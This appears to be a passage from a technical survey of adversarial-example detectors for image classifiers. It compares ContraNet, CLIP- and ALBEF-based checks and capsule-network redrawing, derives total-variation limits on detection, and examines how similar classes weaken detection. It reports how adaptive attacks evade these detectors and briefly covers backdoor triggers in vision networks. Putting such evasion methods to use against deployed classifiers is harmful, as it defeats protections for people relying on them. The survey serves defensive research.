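The assigned class was poor for detecting a mismatch between the input and its neighbour, because the attack had optimised the picture to produce responses for that class much like those of a real member. The responses for the second most likely class separated clean and adversarial pictures better. Using four classes instead of one raised the AUROC against FGSM from 0.941 to 0.998 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.982 to 0.995 on ImageNet.

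Wu and colleagues report AUROCs rather than recall at a fixed false positive rate. With a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, the AUROC was at least 0.997 for all five attacks, none of them targeted. With a different network, the AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.910, or 0.837 when the random forest was trained only on FGSM examples. Against an adaptive attack with a larger budget, the AUROC fell to between 0.625 and 0.641, not far above guessing.

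The method relies on nearby pictures responding in similar directions, which is a problem when classes are similar. If a picture of a husky is altered to be labelled "malamute", its nearest malamute will probably look very much like a husky, and the two should respond alike. The comparison with the noisy copy could still reveal the attack, because it doesn't depend on the neighbour's class. The high ImageNet scores are mildly encouraging, since ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack probably often ends in one of them. But the scores are not broken down by pair of classes, so we can't tell how much of the signal remains for the most similar ones.

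### Modelling each class separately

*GAT* (Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, 2020) trains one detector per class. The dog detector, for example, learns to separate real dog pictures from pictures of other classes that have been altered to pass as dogs. These alterations target the detector itself, so each detector is trained on attempts to evade it. At test time, the classifier's label determines which detector checks the input.

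The dog detector can use all its capacity to check whether an input is really a dog, but it can only succeed if real dogs differ detectably from images altered to be classified as dogs. If the perturbation budget is large enough to give a husky the features of a malamute, the malamute detector's training set will contain nearly identical pictures, some labeled clean and others altered. The detector must then either accept the altered huskies or reject real malamutes.

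*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) introduced a detector called ADA, short for anomaly detection of attacks. ADA uses clean pictures to model the distribution of a layer's activations for each class. It treats the assigned class as the likely destination of an attack and looks for a likely source among the other classes. An attacked picture should fit its destination class unusually badly and some source class unusually well.

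ADA combines the two signs in a score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the activation distributions give an altered picture an 80% chance of being a cat and a 20% chance of being a dog, while the classifier's softmax gives 2% and 98%. With the first pair as p and the second as q, the divergence is 2.63.

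Where the husky and malamute distributions overlap, an input's activations might give 50% for each class. If the classifier gives 98% for malamute, the divergence is 1.27. A clean malamute with the same activations and softmax output also scores 1.27, so no threshold can separate it from an attacked husky. ADA accounts for how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes on clean inputs, and for uncertainty about the source class. This can prevent false alarms on commonly confused pairs, but it cannot distinguish inputs whose activations are the same.

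### Redrawing the picture from its label

*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents ContraNet, a detector that compares the input with a generated picture. An encoder summarises low-level features of the input, such as colour and texture, and a generator draws a new picture from this summary and the assigned label. If the label is right, the new picture should closely resemble the input. If an attack has made the classifier classify a "no vehicles over 3.5 tonnes" sign as "speed limit 80", the generator draws something like a speed-limit sign, which visibly differs from the input.

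ContraNet compares the two pictures in three ways, and rejects the input if any of them fails:

- A trained network judges whether the two pictures show the same class. It is the most useful check for small perturbations.
- A standard formula for structural similarity compares the pixels. It helps mainly with very large perturbations.
- Another network judges whether the redrawn picture looks realistic, since a wrong label tends to produce a poor drawing.

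Yang and colleagues first tested ContraNet against untargeted attacks that were not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% false positive rate, it caught 92.6% of PGD images, 93.6% of BIM images and 92.5% of Carlini–Wagner images. Lowering the false positive rate to 3% reduced these figures to between 81% and 84%. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, ContraNet caught between 97% and 100% of images from the same three attacks at the 5% rate.

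Adaptive attacks did much better. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the strongest one fooled the classifier and evaded ContraNet in about 62% of attempts. This fell to about 10% when Yang and colleagues paired ContraNet with a classifier trained on adversarial images. They also found that, as the budget grew, the images that got past ContraNet looked more like the target class to people. They call this "self-defeat", because an altered car that looks like a horse is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense. A much smaller change may be enough when the classes are similar.

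Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraNet has difficulty with similar classes. The generator could draw nearly the same picture for some of ImageNet's dog breeds. A husky redrawn as a malamute would still look like the input, so ContraNet would have little contradiction to detect.

They argue that this rarely matters for security, because mistaking one breed of dog for another does little harm, and any class that needs protection should look distinctive. I don't think their traffic-sign example supports this, because the signs for 30 and 80 km/h differ by one digit and confusing them could cause a crash.

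ContraNet's test on large photographs used ten broad classes made by merging similar ImageNet classes, partly to provide more training pictures per class. ContraNet caught 92.6% to 96.2% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but merging the classes removed the hardest pairs, so the test doesn't show how well it detects attacks between similar classes.

### Checking with a second model

Models trained on pictures and captions offer another way to compare content with a label. The best known is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, both of which output vectors in the same space. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The cosine similarity between the vectors of a picture and the text "a photo of a dog" then measures how well they match, even without training CLIP on the dataset in question.

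A detector could use CLIP to check the assigned label in this way, but the one in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does not use the label. It uses CLIP to compare each picture with ten fixed phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image that contains tampering", and combines the similarities into one weighted score. The weights come from the main direction in which these similarities vary across 200 clean pictures.

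This works because attacks shift CLIP's image vectors even when the changes are hard to see. On Tiny-ImageNet, with four classifiers and untargeted attacks, AUROC was 0.83 to 0.997 for FGSM, PGD and BIM, but only 0.63 to 0.86 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues think this is because those two attacks follow the edges in a picture, while the others add something closer to random noise. They do not report false positive rates at a fixed threshold. They chose the phrases by performance on validation images, and the obvious candidate, "A noisy image", was almost useless.

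Since the label plays no part, similarity between the source and target classes has no direct effect, but it may have an indirect one. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change will probably find a smaller one between similar classes, and so leave less noise for CLIP to detect. This advantage doesn't apply to attacks that use their full budget regardless of the target.

Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, do check the label. Their system, ConceptLens, uses ALBEF, a model that encodes images and text separately, like CLIP, and then combines them in a further network. ConceptLens inserts the assigned label into the sentence "this is an image of ..." and extracts three kinds of evidence:

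- the similarity between the picture and the sentence;
- the probability that the model gives to the class word when ConceptLens hides it and has the model fill in the gap;
- a map of the parts of the picture that the model associates with that word.

One detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of clean pictures and flags outliers by their Mahalanobis distance, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

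On CIFAR-10, ConceptLens detected all the FGSM images and 93% of the PGD images at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 1% in both cases. It detected only 66% of Carlini–Wagner images, with a false positive rate of 1.5%, and 52.5% of DeepFool images, with a rate of 0.5%. The paper seems to define the false positive rate as the share of attacks missed, but the reported rates can't be that, because a detector that catches 66% of attacks misses 34%, not 1.5%.

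Replacing ALBEF with BLIP, a similar model that requires more computation, raised detection to 99.5% for both of the difficult attacks, with a false positive rate of 1%. Detection therefore depends a good deal on how well the second model can relate the picture to the label, and the low rates with ALBEF do not show that these attacks leave too little evidence to find.

Chang and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on ConceptLens. They argue that one would be impractical or require very large resources, partly because developers would keep the detector private. But Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the method, so an important test is still missing.

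### Would a more detailed description help?

If "husky" and "malamute" imply nearly the same picture, describing each class in more detail might help. Chang and colleagues tested a similar idea with ALBEF, but only for the airplane class. They compared the sentence "This is an image of an airplane" with one that added the sky and another that added the sky, wings and a body. The table gives the detection rate for each sentence, with the false positive rate in brackets.

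| Attack | Airplane | Airplane and sky | Airplane, sky, wings and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 86.0% (1.5%) | 81.5% (2.5%) | 84.5% (1.5%) |
| DeepFool | 76.0% (1.5%) | 76.5% (1.0%) | 81.5% (2.0%) |
| Three-pixel attack | 97.5% (1.5%) | 95.5% (1.0%) | 89.0% (1.0%) |
| JSMA (changes a few influential pixels) | 97.5% (1.5%) | 95.0% (1.5%) | 92.0% (1.5%) |

Detection of FGSM and PGD stayed at 99.5% or higher with every sentence. Extra detail in the sentence improved detection of DeepFool but lowered it for the other three attacks in the table, and sometimes raised the false positive rate. Chang and colleagues suggest that these details may vary more among clean pictures of one class than an attack changes them. For example, an airplane parked in a hangar has no sky behind it.

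This is a small test, and airplanes are not the hardest case. The added words were also not chosen to separate airplanes from a particular similar class, such as birds, which also have wings and a body and often appear against the sky. A description that named the exact difference between two dog breeds, such as huskies and malamutes, might do better. But the result suggests that it would also face a difficulty, because individual huskies vary in colour, markings and build, and the features that distinguish them from malamutes may not be visible in every picture.

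The same paper also tests ConceptLens on training data for image generators, where an attacker may have paired pictures with misleading captions. It caught every dog picture that had a caption about a cat, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. But it could not filter out pictures of Pepsi that an attacker had captioned "cola" to make the generator produce that brand, because the caption was true and there was no mismatch to find. A husky relabelled as a malamute does have a false label, but a model that can't tell the breeds apart can't detect the mismatch either.

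### When a second model adds independent evidence

A second model helps most when it rarely makes the same mistake as the classifier. If it accepts the label "dog" for 95% of real dogs and 2% of clean cats, it is 47.5 times as likely to accept the label for a real dog as for a cat, so its acceptance is strong evidence that the classifier was right. If it accepts "malamute" for 95% of real malamutes but also for 40% of clean huskies, the ratio is only about 2.4.

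In the second case, an attacker who gets the classifier to label a random husky "malamute" will pass the check about 40% of the time, even if the alteration has no effect on the second model. An attacker who can choose the starting picture can do better by picking a husky that the second model already accepts as a malamute. A stricter threshold would stop some of these attacks, but it would also reject more real malamutes.

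The check's usefulness therefore depends on whether the two models confuse the same classes. If the classifier mixes up huskies and malamutes while the second model mixes up huskies and wolves, the second model will usually reject "malamute" for a husky. If both mix up huskies and malamutes, their agreement on "malamute" is weak evidence that the label is correct. This can happen even if the second model is highly accurate overall, because its few mistakes may be concentrated on the same pair.

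The log-odds test, gradient directions and ADA all use the classifier's own activations or scores, so they tend to confuse many of the same classes. ContraNet uses separate networks, but they are trained on the same images and labels as the classifier. ALBEF and BLIP were trained on other data, so they are more likely to confuse different classes, though not necessarily fewer. Many web captions describe a husky only as a dog, so a model trained on them may be worse at telling breeds apart than the classifier it is supposed to check.

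The alteration can also affect both models. Roth and colleagues point out that adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different designs, and Krakover and colleagues found that attacks made on other classifiers also moved CLIP's image vectors. A small shift may not make the second model accept the label of a distant class, but many pictures are already close to the point where it would accept the label of a similar one.

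## What does it mean for two classes to overlap inside a network?

Most of the detectors described so far have trouble with similar classes, and the usual explanation is that the classes overlap inside the network. But "overlap" can mean two things. Class overlap is the extent to which clean inputs of two classes, such as real cats and real dogs, have the same representations. Clean-adversarial overlap is the extent to which attacked inputs labelled "dog" have the same representations as clean inputs labelled "dog".

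Only overlap between clean and adversarial pictures directly limits a detector. When a picture arrives with the label "dog", the detector has to decide whether it is ordinary or altered, but it doesn't have to tell clean cats from clean dogs. However alike cats and dogs are, a detector can catch all the altered cats if the attack leaves them where no clean picture lands. But it will miss altered trucks that an attack moves into the middle of the clean dogs, even though real trucks and real dogs are far apart.

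### A limit on every detector

Suppose a detector uses only the representation at one layer. Let P be the distribution of representations for clean inputs labelled "dog", and Q the distribution for attacked inputs with the same label. Any such detector flags inputs whose representations fall inside some region A of representation space and accepts the rest. Its false positive rate is P(A), and its recall is Q(A), counting only attacks that produced their target label.

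The total variation distance measures how different P and Q are. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it as the largest difference in probability over all regions:

TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they are completely separate. The detector's own region is one of the regions in the definition, so

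recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.3, a detector with a 5% false positive rate can have a recall of at most 35%. A bigger detector network or more training examples can't raise this limit. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because choosing at random among several regions only averages their results.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, apply the same bound to attackers who try to guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. On a plot of recall against the false positive rate, the curve must stay on or below the line recall = false positive rate + TV. The AUROC is therefore at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.755 when TV is 0.3.

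### The limit for two bell curves

Suppose the representation is a single number that follows a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 1, with mean 0 for clean inputs and mean d > 0 for attacked inputs. The best detector flags everything above a threshold, because the higher the number, the more likely it came from an attacked input. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of clean inputs and gives a recall of Φ(d − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

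| Separation d | Total variation distance | Recall the bound allows at 5% false positives | Best possible recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.954 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.683 | 73% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 43% | 26% |

At a separation of 4, the detector catches nearly everything. At a separation of 1, it misses about three attacks in four.

The last two columns differ because the bound is exact only at a threshold halfway between the two means. For a separation of 1, that threshold catches 69% of attacks but also flags 31% of clean inputs, which few operators would accept. At low false positive rates, the bound is much too generous. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a paper on privacy, makes this point and gives a limit that shrinks with the false positive rate α:

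recall ≤ α + √(c·α(1 − α)).

Here c is the chi-square divergence, the average over clean inputs of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is how many times more likely a representation is under attack than in clean data. For two bell curves with a separation of 1, c is about 1.72. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the total variation limit on recall is 38%, the chi-square limit is 4.2%, and the best detector achieves 1.8%. Detection must therefore be poor when the total variation distance is small, and can still be poor at the false positive rates people want when the distance is moderate.

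### How class similarity comes in

The bound has no term for the similarity of the source and target classes, so to connect the two we have to assume something about where attacks put the representation. The usual assumption is that it ends up between the two class regions or inside one of them, and the consequences depend on where it ends up.

- If an altered cat is still among the cats at the layer in question, Q is roughly the distribution of clean cats. Clean-adversarial overlap is then almost the same thing as class overlap.
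- If it lands between the cats and the dogs, it will be closer to typical dogs when the two classes are closer together.
- If it lands in the middle of the dogs, it looks like a dog at that layer, and the similarity of cats and dogs makes no difference.

Suppose the layer has two activations, and each class forms a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction (an identity covariance matrix). The means are (0, 0) for cat, (2, 0) for dog and (10, 0) for truck. The classifier picks the nearest mean, so the boundary between cat and dog is at 1 on the first axis, and the one between dog and truck is at 6. The detector accepts an input if its activations are within 2.45 of the predicted class's mean, a radius that contains 95% of each class.

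| Where the altered cat lands | Label | Distance to that class's mean | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0), just over the dog boundary | dog | 0.99 | accepts |
| (6.01, 0), just over the truck boundary | truck | 3.99 | flags |
| (10, 0), at the truck mean | truck | 0 | accepts |
| (1.01, 5), over the dog boundary but off to one side | dog | 5.10 | flags |

The first altered cat is not unusual for a dog, since 61% of real dogs are farther from the dog mean. Only about one real truck in 2,900 is as far from the truck mean as the altered cat in the second row. A cat starting at the cat mean would have to move 7.55 units to pass as a truck, but only just over 1 unit to pass as a dog.

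The last two rows break the assumption that attacks stop between the classes. The detector misses an attack strong enough to reach the truck mean, even though cats and trucks are far apart. It detects an attack that also pushes the representation sideways, despite cats and dogs overlapping so much here that 16% of clean cats are already on the dog side of the boundary.

The example also covers only one detector. If every attack stopped just over the dog boundary, a different detector could catch them all by flagging the strip between 1 and 1.02. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it would flag only about 1% of the clean pictures labelled "dog". The total variation distance in the bound would then be close to 1, even though the distance detector catches nothing. The strip detector might work on attacks such as DeepFool, which stop soon after they cross the boundary, but it would not work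 against the attacks that Roth and colleagues tested, which left images slightly farther from the boundary than clean ones.

### Where attacked inputs actually land

The evidence from real networks is mixed, and the type of attack explains much of the difference. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) followed untargeted attacks through three networks, two for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. At each layer, it searched the training images of the source class and the predicted class for an attacked input's nearest neighbours, and counted how many came from each class. In the first layers, most neighbours came from the source class.

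After that, the attacks diverged. For PGD, almost all the neighbours in the CIFAR-10 network came from the wrong class after several layers. For Carlini–Wagner, which minimises the change to the image, most of the neighbours near the last hidden layer often still came from the source class. The network misclassified these images even though their activations were still closer to the right class. This is consistent with the attack leaving an input between two classes, or even inside the source class, so class similarity should matter for these images.

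PGD images seem to land well inside the wrong class, even when the two classes look nothing alike. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao et al., 2019) plots the second-to-last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for real trucks, real birds and altered trucks that the network labelled "bird". The altered trucks landed in the centre of the birds. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances, so it is only rough evidence of how completely the two groups mixed.

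Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured something similar without a plot. They studied neural collapse, which happens when training continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly. The images of each class gather tightly around their mean in the second-to-last layer, and the class means, measured from the overall mean, spread out until every pair is at the same angle. For ten classes this angle is about 96 degrees, the largest that every pair can have at once. Because the clusters are tight and far apart, class overlap on the training images is close to zero.

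Su and colleagues then attacked CIFAR-10 training images with a budget of 8/255, targeting the next class on the list for each image. Every attack succeeded. The mean representation of the attacked images pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the target class, so the attacks had moved the images from one tight cluster to near another, even though the classes were separated as far as possible.

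The attacked images were still more scattered than clean ones, and their means varied in length, whereas the clean means all had about the same length. A detector that compares only directions, as cosine similarity does, would miss the difference in length, but one that also uses lengths might catch some of the attacks. Neural collapse is also much weaker on test images, where clean inputs are more spread out, so an attacked input would be harder to distinguish from them.

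Pócoš and colleagues also measured how much attacked images mix with clean test images, using the soft nearest neighbour loss, a score that is high when an input's neighbours often belong to the other group. The two groups mixed heavily in the MNIST networks, though slightly less towards the last layers. But the score compares attacked images with all clean images, regardless of label. An altered 4 that is still surrounded by clean 4s counts as thoroughly mixed, even though a detector that uses the network's label, 9, could flag it. Measuring the overlap that limits such a detector requires comparing attacked images with clean images that got the same label.

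### How much do classes overlap?

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) measured how similar CIFAR-10 classes are inside networks with backdoors. A network has a backdoor if someone has tampered with its training images so that a trigger, such as a small patch, makes it output a chosen target class. Their networks covered eight types of backdoor, and they took most measurements at the last convolutional layer.

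For each target class, the method learns a mask that keeps the activations the network needs to recognise that class. It then averages the cosine similarity between pictures, counting negative values as zero. Clean pictures of other classes had an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.39 to pictures of the target class, depending on the backdoor, while pictures within the target class averaged 0.50 to 0.77 to one another. Yang, Miller and Kesidis attribute the similarity between classes to shared features, such as the eyes and legs that dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have.

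These figures show that different classes share activations, but they don't measure how often a cat and a dog have the same representation. The networks still classified about 91% of clean test pictures correctly, so most pictures were separable. The figures are also averages over all the source classes. Cats and dogs are probably more alike than cats and trucks, but we can't work out how much more from these averages.

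The same paper repeats the measurement after adding the trigger to the source pictures. This parallels clean-adversarial overlap, because the network assigns these altered pictures to the target class. The table shows four of the eight backdoors.

| Trigger | Clean source pictures and target class | Source pictures with trigger and target class | Within target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
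| One changed pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Noise that depends on the picture | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Reduced range of colours | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The two networks with the lowest similarity between clean classes had the highest similarity to the target class once the trigger was added. For the other six backdoors, adding the trigger slightly lowered the similarity to the target class, but still produced the target label at least 84% of the time. These numbers should not be applied to adversarial examples, because a network learns to respond to a backdoor trigger during training. Still, the overlap between clean classes can be low when the overlap between triggered inputs and the target class is high.

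On CIFAR-100, some pairs of classes are almost impossible to tell apart by their prototypes. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained with six prototypes for each of the 100 classes. They counted two prototypes of different classes as colliding if their cosine similarity was above 0.99, an angle of less than about 8 degrees. They found 55 colliding pairs, involving 9.17% of the prototypes. The collisions were mainly between classes such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

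Since 9.17% of 600 is 55, there were as many colliding pairs as colliding prototypes, so some prototypes must have collided with more than one other. Two classes can also overlap only partly. For example, one leopard prototype may coincide with a tiger prototype while the other five leopard prototypes are well separated from it.

Before training, Peng and colleagues estimated how varied each class was and gave it a suitable number of prototypes instead of always six. Collisions fell from 55 to 0. When they shuffled the same prototype counts among the classes, collisions still fell to 18, so most of the improvement did not depend on matching the count to the class.

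The improvement is also smaller than it looks from the count. In the new network, the closest two prototypes of different classes had a cosine similarity of 0.987, just below the 0.99 cut-off, so they were still only about 9 degrees apart. The researchers wanted to detect pictures from outside the 100 classes and did not test adversarial examples. On that task, the average share of outside pictures that the detector wrongly accepted fell from 33.4% to 30.1%.

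### What another view of the input can reveal

The total variation bound applies to one representation at a time. If clean and attacked inputs overlap completely in the last layer, no detector can separate them using that layer alone, but a detector that uses an earlier layer may still be able to. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) uses a general result that applying the same function to samples from two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between the distributions. Each stage of a network computes its output from the output of the stage before, so the distance can only shrink or stay the same from the pixels to the last layer. In principle, the best detector for the raw picture is at least as good as the best detector for any layer, though finding it may be much harder.

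Su and colleagues found that early layers keep useful information. Their attacks cut the full network's accuracy to zero, but assigning attacked images to the nearest class mean in an early layer was right about 40% of the time. By their measures, clean and attacked images looked alike in these layers. Detection is possible there because an altered cat still looks like a cat, and the detector compares it with clean dogs. But if the attack has barely changed the early representation, a detector using that layer can separate altered cats from clean dogs only as well as it can separate clean cats from clean dogs. This makes detection harder when the two classes are similar.

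A single measurement of a layer can miss information that the layer contains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, measured the activations of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images along one direction in a layer of CLIP, and the two groups overlapped substantially. They then edited the layer's weights so that a typical attack would produce a large response in that direction. After the edit, clean images stayed near zero and attacked images moved to much higher values. The edit only added a fixed linear function of the activations entering the layer, so those activations already contained the difference.

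Neural collapse can hide detail in the same way. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes a network trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes, one of which combined airplanes and dogs. In the last layer, pictures from the same original class were still closer together, so the merged class had not collapsed completely to its mean, which would have made airplanes and dogs indistinguishable there. An altered cat picture inside the dog cluster might likewise keep a trace of its source class, though the experiment did not involve attacks.

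The bound on the classifier's layer does not apply to a second model, because that model computes its own representation from the picture. Its output can also contain evidence beyond its confidence in a label. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked CLIP-style models and compared each picture with a bank of general phrases unrelated to the class names. An attacked picture can get a confident label and a plausible similarity to that label while its similarities to the general phrases form an unusual pattern. A small network trained on summaries of these patterns detected attacks better than the embedding-distance methods they tested under the same conditions.

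## Are attacks aimed at a similar class harder to detect?

An attacker who alters a cat picture can aim for "dog" or for "truck". If a detector misses more of the altered cats labelled "dog" than of those labelled "truck", similarity makes detection harder. The overlap bound can't answer this question, because it depends on where the attack leaves the picture and not on how alike the two classes are. The most direct test would measure the undetected rate for every pair of source and target classes. Qin and colleagues came closest in their study of capsule networks, which measured attack success for each pair but reported detection only as an average over all pairs.

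### Redrawing a picture from one capsule

In a capsule network, units called capsules each output a small vector. The vector's length indicates whether a feature is present, and its direction describes properties of the feature, such as its position or slant. The last layer has one capsule for each class, and the network predicts the class whose capsule outputs the longest vector.

A second network then redraws the picture from the winning capsule's vector, with the other classes' vectors set to zero. The detector flags the input if its ℓ2 distance from the redrawn picture exceeds the 95th percentile of such distances for clean pictures.

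*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) describes an early version of the detector and illustrates why this kind of detection can work. For clean digits, the capsule of the correct class usually gave a sensible picture and the other capsules did not. When an attack made the network label a 6 as "1", the redrawn picture looked more like a 1 than the input did, so the distance between the two was large.

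By the same reasoning, attacks aimed at a similar class should be harder to detect. Suppose the threshold is 6, a shirt redrawn as a T-shirt is 5 away from the original, and a bag redrawn as a pullover is 12 away. The altered shirt passes as soon as its label changes, but the altered bag also has to change until it is within 6 of its redrawn version.

Qin and colleagues built two convolutional networks to test how much the capsules themselves mattered. A convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers, scans the picture with small filters. In the first network, they divided the last hidden layer into one group of activations per class and redrew the picture from the predicted class's group alone. In the second, they redrew it from the whole layer, regardless of the predicted class. Both networks and the capsule network had the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on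 clean pictures.

### How many attacks went undetected

Qin and colleagues chose each target at random from the wrong classes. They used large perturbation budgets, about 76/255 on MNIST and 25/255 on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of attempts that produced the target label, and the second is the undetected rate. The detector-aware attack is a version of PGD that takes the redrawing into account.

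| Dataset | Network | Standard PGD | Detector-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule | 86% / 0% | 50.7% / 33.7% |
| MNIST | Convolutional, one class's activations | 95% / 0% | 98.6% / 68.1% |
| MNIST | Convolutional, whole layer | 100% / 0% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule | 55% / 10% | 53.7% / 29.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional, one class's activations | 89% / 28% | 78.1% / 72.0% |
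| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional, whole layer | 98% / 19% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
| SVHN | Capsule | 84% / 46% | 82.0% / 79.2% |
| SVHN | Convolutional, one class's activations | 99% / 90% | 99.0% / 97.9% |
| SVHN | Convolutional, whole layer | 100% / 86% | 99.5% / 99.3% |

For the first convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the paper's main text gives 89.8% and 84.4% under the detector-aware attack, while its appendix gives the lower figures in the table. The main text's figures are probably a copying error, because the appendix lists the same pair as the result of an untargeted attack.

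The capsule network had the lowest undetected rate in every row of the detector-aware results, but on MNIST this was mostly because the attack often failed to change the label. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of successful attacks that escaped detection. On MNIST, that share was 66% for the capsule network and 69% and 75% for the convolutional networks. The detector itself made a bigger difference on Fashion-MNIST, where 55% of successful attacks escaped it on the capsule network and over 90% did on the other two. On SVHN, about 97% or more escaped on all three networks. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the ℓ2 distance, which is a poor measure of visual similarity for colour photographs.

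The detector may still have caused some of the attacks to fail. On MNIST, the success rate against the capsule network fell from 86% to 50.7% when the attacker also had to evade detection, while the rates for the convolutional networks barely changed. Frosst and colleagues had also found that when their attack gave enough weight to evading the capsule detector, it often became impossible to get the wrong label.

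An attacker could achieve higher undetected rates than these. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) reports a later attack that significantly raised both the success rate and the undetected rate on Fashion-MNIST, although the changes to some of the undetected pictures became noticeable.

### Success for each pair of classes

Qin and colleagues plotted the success rate of the detector-aware attack for each of the 90 pairs of source and target classes in Fashion-MNIST. Against the capsule network, the rate varied widely and was much higher for pairs that look alike. Against the two convolutional networks, it varied much less and was not related to how alike the classes look. Frosst and colleagues had found an extreme case in the earlier version, where no attack on the capsule network turned a shoe into trousers.

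Qin and colleagues consider the capsule network's pattern desirable. If a network has to make mistakes, they would rather it confuse a shirt with a T-shirt than a bag with a pullover. The contrast with the convolutional networks also suggests that similar targets are not always easier to reach, since they have little advantage when an attacker can push the classifier into any class.

The evidence for the pattern is a plot with boxes of different sizes. The paper gives no measure of how alike two classes are and no correlation between similarity and success, so we can't tell how strong the pattern is. It may well be real, because the ten classes include some obvious groups, such as tops and footwear.

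The plot also counts every attack that gets the target label, whether or not the detector catches it. The undetected rate for a pair is the product of two quantities:

undetected rate = (share of attempts that get the target label) × (share of those that escape detection).

The plot gives only the first. When that share is low, the undetected rate must also be low, so very few shoes can have passed as trousers. But a high success rate doesn't imply a high undetected rate. Suppose 90% of attacks from shirt to T-shirt get the target label and 20% of those escape detection, while 20% of attacks from bag to pullover succeed and 90% of those escape. Both pairs have an undetected rate of 18%, even though the detector is far better at catching the altered shirts. The plot doesn't rule out such a case.

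Attacks aimed at a similar class probably went undetected more often on the capsule network, although Qin and colleagues did not measure this. The attacker has to produce a picture close to its own redrawn version, and a shirt is already fairly close to a T-shirt. The success rates also come from an attack that was trying to evade detection, so a pair with a low success rate may be one where the attacker couldn't both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

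### Pictures that come to look like the target

Many of the undetected attacks on the capsule network no longer looked like their source class. Qin and colleagues randomly sampled successful, undetected attacks on SVHN with a target class of 0, and many of the altered house numbers looked like zeros. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) tested this impression on people. The researchers first added two checks to the capsule detector. One flags a picture if some other class's capsule redraws it more closely than the winning capsule does. The other flags it if the network labels the redrawn picture differently from the input. In one example, the network labelled an altered 4 as "3" but labelled the redrawn picture "4", so the second check caught it.

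They then asked online workers to label 1,500 SVHN pictures, with five people labelling each one. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The attacker had no access to the network's parameters and made the altered pictures on a substitute network. Among pictures on which all five people agreed, people also gave the target label to 69.7% of the undetected attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary convolutional network.

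The difference is large, but it comes from a selected group of pictures. Depending on the attack, only 28.7% or 37.0% of attempts got the target label from the capsule network, and the human study used only those that also escaped detection. These may have come mostly from digits that already look alike, such as 3 and 8, but the study doesn't break the results down by pair of digits. Requiring all five people to agree also removes the most ambiguous pictures. The share was lower when the attacker had full access to the capsule network.

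The effect was also weaker on CIFAR-10. The altered pictures were much harder to identify than clean ones, but they did not reliably resemble the target class. The researchers selected one picture per target class, altered with a budget of 25/255, that did show features of the target.

### Is it a mistake to accept them?

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a house number 6 until the network and most people classify it as 0, and the detector accepts it. Qin and colleagues argue that the detector is behaving correctly. It is meant to catch labels that don't fit the picture, and this label fits. Accepting the picture is also correct under the error-region definition, because its true class is now 0.

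The opposite answer is based on the detector's purpose. If a bank uses it to protect scanned cheques, a 6 that an attacker has turned into a 0 is a successful fraud, however convincing the 0 looks, because the attacker got the label they chose. The corrupted-instance definition supports this answer. Detection may even be more important when the image would also fool a person, because nobody is likely to notice the change later.

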